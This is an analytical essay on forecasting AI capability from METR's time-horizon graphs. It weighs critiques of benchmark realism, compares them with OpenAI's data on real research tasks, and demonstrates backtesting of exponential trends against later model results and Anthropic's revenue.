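Kwa and colleagues listed five such differences in their original paper, and Witkin starts his critique from them. Software can score every task in the suite, so none depends much on taste or values. The model does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to economize on a scarce resource or penalize it for a single mistake. The environment changes little unless the model changes it. Kwa later added that the tasks need little context, so someone who has never seen the code can start work. Lee points out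 that in real workplaces people may not know what needs doing and can disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

Developers can also use automatically graded tasks for reinforcement learning, so models get much more practice on this kind of work. Kwa writes that METR would essentially have to make more realistic training exercises than the AI companies do to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate performance at all.

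METR therefore expects models to do better on benchmarks than on real tasks in the same field. In 2025 it did not know whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress, which is the most important thing for a forecaster to find out. If models' time horizons are always a tenth as long on real work, the trend line is lower but has the same doubling time. If their time horizons grow more slowly on real work, benchmark results become a worse guide to it with every doubling.

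### Witkin's critique and METR's answers

Witkin thinks the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. His best evidence comes from METR's own paper. Kwa and colleagues scored every task of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness factors" that capture some of the ways real work differs from tests. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the paper's headline result.

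Low success on messy tasks would have made a better headline for anyone asking what AI could do at work in early 2025, when the best model in the paper had a time horizon of one hour. METR wrote then that AI agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as the work of a remote executive assistant. But this low success is evidence about how capable the models were at the time. It would count against the doubling time only if scores on messy tasks were also rising more slowly than scores on other tasks.

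Witkin also worries that models may have memorized some of the answers, which would raise their scores unevenly. About 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, and he estimates a similar share for METR's suite. When METR later left out its public tasks, most models' horizons changed little, though Claude Opus 4.6's fell sharply. METR may still have included private tasks whose solutions are available elsewhere.

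His third complaint is about the people METR timed. For its 97 HCAST tasks, METR used 286 successful attempts, about three per task. It recruited the engineers who made them mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly.

The bonuses reduce this incentive, though. Testers who succeeded got extra pay for half the task's average time, and the fastest also got extra pay for the full average time. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone who finishes first in three hours gets nine hours' pay: three for the work, two for succeeding and four for being fastest. Someone who stretches the task to five hours and succeeds, but isn't the fastest, gets seven. Working slowly pays more only for people who don't expect to be fastest, so the scheme may have inflated some task lengths, but probably not most.

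Kwa does not name Witkin in his note, but he accepts several of these points. He says that top engineers would be faster than METR's testers, and that other reasonable conventions for human times could change the horizon by more than a quarter. His defence of the long-run slope deals with errors that stay constant over time. It is weaker against another problem he raises, which is that METR's suite could favour skills that are about to improve, because METR mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within one or two years.

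### Why a doubled horizon does not double automation

Suppose a job's working hours are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over tasks from one minute to one working month. That range covers 13.3 doublings. If a model could take over exactly the tasks shorter than its horizon, each doubling of the horizon would automate another 7.5% of the job. Doubling the horizon from two hours to four would raise the automated share from 52% to 59%.

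Even this overstates how useful the model is, because many tasks can't be handed to a model that succeeds only 50% of the time. Kwa writes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, particularly those where mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

Halving the number of human interventions also saves less than half of the time people spend on them, because the remaining failures are more complex. If a long task requires two interventions of 25 minutes instead of four of 15, human time falls only from 60 minutes to 50. To calculate the saving, METR would need records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and writing code themselves.

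Even the definition of a time horizon becomes unclear when the horizon is very long. Most projects that take people months involve collaboration, whereas every task in METR's original suite is self-contained. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. He says there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks that involved interaction between the model and a person.

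### OpenAI's research tasks

The first detailed data on real work came from AI companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents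 now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* uses broader categories and reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

We can roughly compare these results with METR's graph by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. For each month, we then draw METR's success curve through the two groups' success rates and read off the horizon.

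| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

*Calculated from two success rates per month. The 80% values are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than two hours.*

The 50% horizon grew fast, though more slowly than on METR's newest suite, where it doubles about every 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because success rose faster on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve.

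### Is the gap to the graphs widening?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the 80% level to argue that the best-known AI forecasts are badly wrong about real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's research tasks and 9 minutes for similar work at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. He recognizes that exponential growth soon closes gaps of this size, since even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. His more serious claim, based on OpenAI's results from June to October, is that the gap is growing.

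The two-point calculation supports him on direction. UK AISI estimates that METR's 80% horizon doubles about every four months, which would mean 1.75 doublings between March and October. The rise from 13 to 16 minutes is less than 0.4 of a doubling. At that success rate, the gap would have grown by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months. At the 50% level, where METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would have grown by a factor of only about 1.5. A claim that real work is falling behind therefore needs to specify the success rate.

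#### Whether the two measures are comparable

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from whose speed is used to measure task length. METR timed skilled programmers who were new to the code, while a company's own specialists can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such specialists, the same work counts as a much shorter task for OpenAI than for METR. Naam mentions this and replies that his gaps are larger than tenfold. But dividing them by ten leaves factors of only 3.3 and 4.1, or seven to eight months of progress at four months per doubling.

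The benchmark side of the ratio is also an estimate. Naam did not have METR results for the relevant OpenAI and Google models, so he inferred their horizons from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling. On the other side of the ratio, he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

None of this explains a widening gap, because a constant error doesn't change the growth rates. A change in the tasks could explain it. METR gives every model the same suite, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as the models improve. If they delegate harder work within each length group, the rise in success rates understates real progress.

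The mix could also shift in the other direction. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks for model-serving systems. If researchers delegate only coding in March, and monitoring makes up 39% of delegated tasks by October, average success rises from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the models.

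The standard for "success" also varies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so the two reports are hard to combine into one series. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

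Naam has good evidence that test horizons greatly overstate what AI does reliably at work. His evidence for slower growth is weaker because it covers only a few months at one company, uses a success rate where small changes in the slope of the curve matter most, and relies on a set of tasks that may have changed during that time.

### Work that calls for judgement

The gap between tests and work could matter most for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic was the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm in November. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote at the time that an intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. But METR had measured the doubled pace by scores on well-specified tests, and researchers also have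 to decide which experiments are worth running.

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November 2026 report. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

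Results on test design have improved. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These grades rank the models but don't measure the gaps between them, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Models can struggle with open-ended research even when a program measures the result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR experiment based on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 of work on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. It let six AI models each spend up to $10,000 per run. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, while people would gain about 4% for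 the same money at the estimated rate. On smaller budgets, the strongest models were cheaper than people. METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain. The models also started from code that people had already improved many times.

OpenAI's staff described their own work similarly. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights, according to Infobae.

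### Real work is improving too

Defenders of the graphs can point out that success rates on OpenAI's tasks doubled or nearly tripled in seven months. If a rough estimate of 2 hours 13 minutes for the 50% horizon is right, agents in October 2026 did about as well on real research tasks as GPT-5 did on METR's first suite 14 months earlier. On this view, the graph predicts progress on real research tasks about a year too early, and forecasts based on it need later dates more than a different slope.

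The length of the delay again depends on the success rate. If the horizon on real work doubles every five months, as it did at the 50% level, a 100-fold gap closes in less than three years. If it doubles every 19 months, as it did at the 80% level, closing the gap takes more than ten years.

Researchers also find the agents very useful despite their failures. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. A separate survey asked OpenAI's researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power in one question and 40% of its staff in another. These answers show how much the researchers value the agents now, though people can badly misjudge what a tool is worth.

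A fixed task avoids the problem of a changing mix. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same research task, which was to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. The program's running time was the measure of success. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

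## Testing extrapolations against what happened next

The choice of window, curve or task suite can move a forecast by years. Forecasters can test each choice with a backtest, in which they fit a trend only to data up to some past date and compare its forecast with later measurements.

### How to run a backtest

1. Choose a cutoff date and keep only the data that existed then.
2. Fit the trend by a rule written down beforehand, which fixes the window, the models and the curve.
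3. Extend the trend by a set distance, such as six months.
4. Compare the forecast with the later measurement.
5. Move the cutoff forward and repeat until the data run out.

METR revises its old estimates, which makes it harder to limit a backtest to data that existed at the cutoff. In August 2025, METR estimated o3's time horizon at 92 minutes, but its estimate on TH1.1 is 121 minutes. A backtest with an August 2025 cutoff that uses the newer value starts 0.4 doublings above the estimate available then.

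The error is easiest to read in doublings:

error = log₂(forecast / measured value).

Measured in doublings, the error is −1 for a forecast of half the measured value and +1 for a forecast of twice the value. In minutes, the second error would be twice as large as the first. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of T₁ days and the true one is T₂, the error after d days is d/T₁ − d/T₂. This error grows with d, so a six-month forecast will usually look better than a two-year forecast made by the same method.

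A backtest also needs simple forecasts to compare with the exponential fit, such as no change or the same increase every month. If the exponential fit misses by one doubling, that is a good result when the simple forecasts miss by three, but a poor one when the constant-increase forecast misses by only a quarter of a doubling.

### A forecast that fell short

Suppose a forecaster in February 2025 started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes and wanted to predict the frontier horizon on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that day, and METR put its horizon at 719 minutes, or about 12 hours.

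| Assumption | Forecast (minutes) | Error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | −3.6 |
| Same gain in minutes per day as from o1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 145 | −2.3 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 191 | −1.9 |
| Doubling every 143 days | 321 | −1.2 |
| Doubling every four months | 430 | −0.7 |
| Doubling every three months | 830 | +0.2 |

The 207-day figure is the long-run trend since 2019. A forecaster using only recent models could have got doubling times similar to the shorter ones. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues give 143 days on their full set of tasks and about three months on an earlier set without the very short tasks. The trend since 2019 predicted much less accurately than any of these shorter doubling times, and only a little better than a straight line in minutes.

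Even this comparison slightly favours the long window, because the 207-day fit includes o3, which came out after the cutoff. The first version of the paper gave 212 days, which lowers the forecast to 186 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found o3 significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), an early warning that the trend might no longer hold. If it did still hold, a model would rarely land so far from the line by chance.

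#### The changed suite and the noisy endpoint

METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 on the newer task suite, TH1.1, but the trend came from the older one, TH1.0. According to METR, the new estimates for models it remeasured were generally within the old confidence intervals, but the changes varied in size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. If the new suite also raised Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 55%, its horizon on the old suite would have been about 464 minutes. The long-window forecast would then be 1.3 doublings too low, the four-month forecast almost exactly right, and the three-month forecast 0.8 doublings too high.

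Measurement error matters more. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the four-month forecast but not the long-window forecast of just over three hours. Measured against the lowest adjusted value in Barry's note, 5 hours 20 minutes, the long-window forecast misses by 0.7 doublings, the four-month forecast by 0.4 and the three-month forecast by 1.4. The evidence that a four-month doubling time beat the long-run trend is therefore fairly robust, but the apparent success of the three-month doubling time is not.

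The choice of endpoint also makes the miss look larger. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. In a backtest that stopped at GPT-5.2, the extrapolation from the long window would have been about 1.2 doublings too low instead of 1.9.

### Moving the cutoff forward

Using several cutoffs makes the result depend less on any one endpoint. The next table shows three forecasts, each about six months ahead, based on METR's TH1.1 values. All three use the same two doubling times to keep the arithmetic simple. A full backtest would refit the doubling times at every cutoff.

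| Starting model | Model forecast | Days ahead | Error, no change | Error, 207 days | Error, four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | 164 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | −1.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 182 | −1.7 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Average size of error | | | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

*Errors in doublings. All values except Claude Opus 4.6's are from before METR's correction of March 2026.*

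Both exponentials were clearly more accurate than the forecast of no change, and the four-month pace was the most accurate on average. But the slower long-run trend was more accurate on the middle forecast, from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, so that test alone would have given a slight reason to prefer it.

#### The forecast of a one-month horizon

Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he thought the paper "did well" in estimating the long-run slope and the date for a one-month horizon. He also wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. A seven-month doubling time described the years before 2025 well, but it would have given growth of only 2.4 times over those nine months.

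The paper's forecast of a one-month horizon can't be settled yet, since its central estimate is mid-2029 and its 80% interval begins in mid-2028. GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026, only two doublings short of a month. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about 324 days for models to reach a month in mid-2028, and to about 500 days for them to reach it in mid-2029. Unless progress slows sharply, the forecast will turn out too late. The 40-hour figure is a round number and comes from a different suite, but even if the true value were 20 hours, three doublings at the old pace of 207 days would bring the horizon to a month in May 2028.

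### A forecast that overshot

Forecasters extrapolate business measures the same way. A common one is annualized revenue, or run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $30 billion on 6 April 2026. That is 1.74 doublings in 96 days, or one every 55 days.

At that pace, the figure would have reached about $130 billion after another 116 days, at the end of July. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion.

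| Forecast for the end of July 2026 | Run rate ($ billion) | Error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| No change since April | 30 | −1.1 |
| Same gain in dollars per day | 55 | −0.2 |
| Doubling every 55 days | 130 | +1.0 |

*Errors are approximate, because "over $30 billion" and "over $65 billion" are lower limits.*

The exponential forecast was barely more accurate than assuming that growth had stopped, and much less accurate than a straight line in dollars. Extended to the end of October, the exponential gives about $400 billion. The latest figure in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), from 11 November, is $81 billion, so the forecast was by then more than two doublings too high.

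Anthropic's accounts support the Reuters figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, on the company's amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. Four times the third-quarter figure is about $68 billion. Revenue in the first quarter was $4.7 billion, so growth slowed from a rate of one doubling every 70 days between the first and second quarters to one every 166 days between the second and third.

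Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, which relied on press reports of the third-quarter result, called the change in revenue growth "a modest slowdown". It was modest in dollars, since revenue rose by $5.4 billion after a rise of $6.9 billion, but the doubling time more than doubled, which is severe for anyone extrapolating an exponential. The article leaves open whether growth will stay exponential or demand is nearing saturation. This matters because Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, almost all of it to computing, and needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to pay for it.

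The 55-day pace came from two points at either end of a period of unusually fast growth. Over the 12 months to September 2026, Anthropic's trailing revenue grew about 13-fold, or one doubling every 99 days. Starting from April's $30 billion, that slower pace would have given about $68 billion for the end of July. Nobody could have calculated the 99-day pace in April, because it depends on the summer's results, but it shows how much faster revenue grew in the spring than over the year as a whole.

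The recent pace predicted METR's time horizons in 2025 better than the long-run trend did, but it predicted Anthropic's revenue in 2026 very badly. One difference is that the faster time-horizon trend already covered a year or more and had a plausible lasting cause, reasoning models, while the revenue trend covered three months.

### How forecasters did

AI forecasters rarely rely on a single trend line. Cotra combined the long-run trend with judgement to forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a middle 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. With some weeks of the year left, GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about 40 hours, which is 0.7 doublings above her median and at the top of that range. This is a moderate miss, but on its own it is weak evidence about her method, because one outcome in five should fall above the 80th percentile if her ranges are well calibrated.

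Expert panels seem to have erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark performance suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The experts forecast many different things, though, and underestimating benchmark scores doesn't mean they are wrong about when AI will transform the economy.

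Nobody can yet check forecasts of such distant events against results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". Language models drafted most of the paper's text under the team's direction. The paper cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The shift suggests that the earlier answers were unreliable, but it doesn't show that the new date is right.

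#### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it gave numbers for particular dates. A simple way to grade it is to divide actual progress by the progress it predicted for the same period. A commenter on tdo's post did part of this in August 2025 for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out in April, and the scenario predicted 85% by the end of August. The best score had reached 75%, a gain of 11 of the 21 predicted percentage points, or about half.

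The scenario scores lower on the 80% time horizon. The best model had a horizon of about 15 minutes in April 2025. The scenario's curve rose four doublings to four hours by the end of the year, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42 minutes, which is 1.5 doublings. Progress was therefore a little under 40% of the predicted pace.

By late 2026, another of the scenario's predictions looked too slow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. It adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These comparisons are looser than the benchmark ones because METR's estimate is uncertain.

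*AI 2027* overestimated test results in 2025 and may have underestimated how soon research at a leading company would speed up. Averaging these errors into a single grade would hide both. Naam thinks the scenario's forecasts for real work are far too high, but writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario's authors and other forecasters have in many cases been "stunningly accurate".

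### How much a few backtests can show

A dozen backtests can provide much less evidence than a dozen independent tests if their forecast periods overlap. If a forecaster makes a six-month forecast every month for a year, each one shares five of its six months with the next. The 12 forecasts together cover 17 months, which is less than three separate six-month periods. One surprising model release can make six of the 12 forecasts wrong.

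Measurement errors also link the forecasts. In the table of three forecasts, GPT-5 is the endpoint of one and the starting point of another. If GPT-5's true horizon was half a doubling lower than METR's estimate, the long-run trend's error shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5 doublings on the first forecast and grows from 0.9 to 1.4 on the last.

Three comparisons would be too few to show which method is better, even if they were independent. The four-month pace won two of them, but if there are no ties, one of the two methods always wins at least two out of three. If the methods were equally good, one of them would still win all three a quarter of the time. The chance of one method winning every comparison drops below 5% only with six comparisons, which would take three years of separate six-month forecasts.

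An extrapolation can also be wrong even when it agrees with older data. The trend since 2019 matched the one Kwa and colleagues found for recent models when they excluded the shortest tasks, but it underestimated progress over the following year.

The choice of cases also makes extrapolation look worse than it usually is, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's revenue are well known partly for having surprised people. The capability results are not independent of one another. The long-run METR trend, the S-curve that put the maximum near 200 minutes and AISI's earlier cyber trends all proved too low within about a year, and the same new generation of models exceeded all three. These three misses are closer to one piece of evidence that progress sped up than to three that AI forecasts are generally too low.

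A large miss can still rule out a particular forecast. If a growth rate implies $400 billion and the company reports $81 billion, noise in the figures can't explain the gap. A backtest gives much weaker grounds for trusting the method that happened to do best, because its success may depend on conditions that have since changed.

### What to write down in advance

Many forecasts are too vague to score. For example, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, without stating a doubling time or measuring period. By November 2026, METR's newest results still showed growth of about tenfold a year. Growth could still slow before the end of 2027, but even then readers could disagree about whether it had.

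Cotra's forecast included a number, a range and a date, but she could not have known that the test would be too limited to check it. Her median was above 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement on TH1.1, so nobody could have scored it properly without a new suite. Forecasters should therefore name the suite and say which results will count if METR replaces it.

A forecast for 31 December has to specify whether unreleased models count, and whether it covers models released by then or results published by then. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its graph 25 days after the model's release, and warns that the gap between starting a measurement and publishing it can be significant. The forecast should also give the success rate, the starting value, the doubling time and the period of data used to estimate it, a range with a stated probability, and a forecast from at least one simple alternative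 method.

For example, a forecaster could predict the longest 50% horizon on TH2 among models publicly released by 1 June 2027, counting results that METR publishes by 1 September. Starting from 40 hours on 3 September 2026, a doubling time of 110 days gives about 220 hours, 207 days gives about 100, and no change gives 40. The midpoint between the fast and slow trends, measured in doublings, is roughly 150 hours. The two forecasts are only 1.2 doublings apart, so a result between 120 and 180 hours would hardly favour either.
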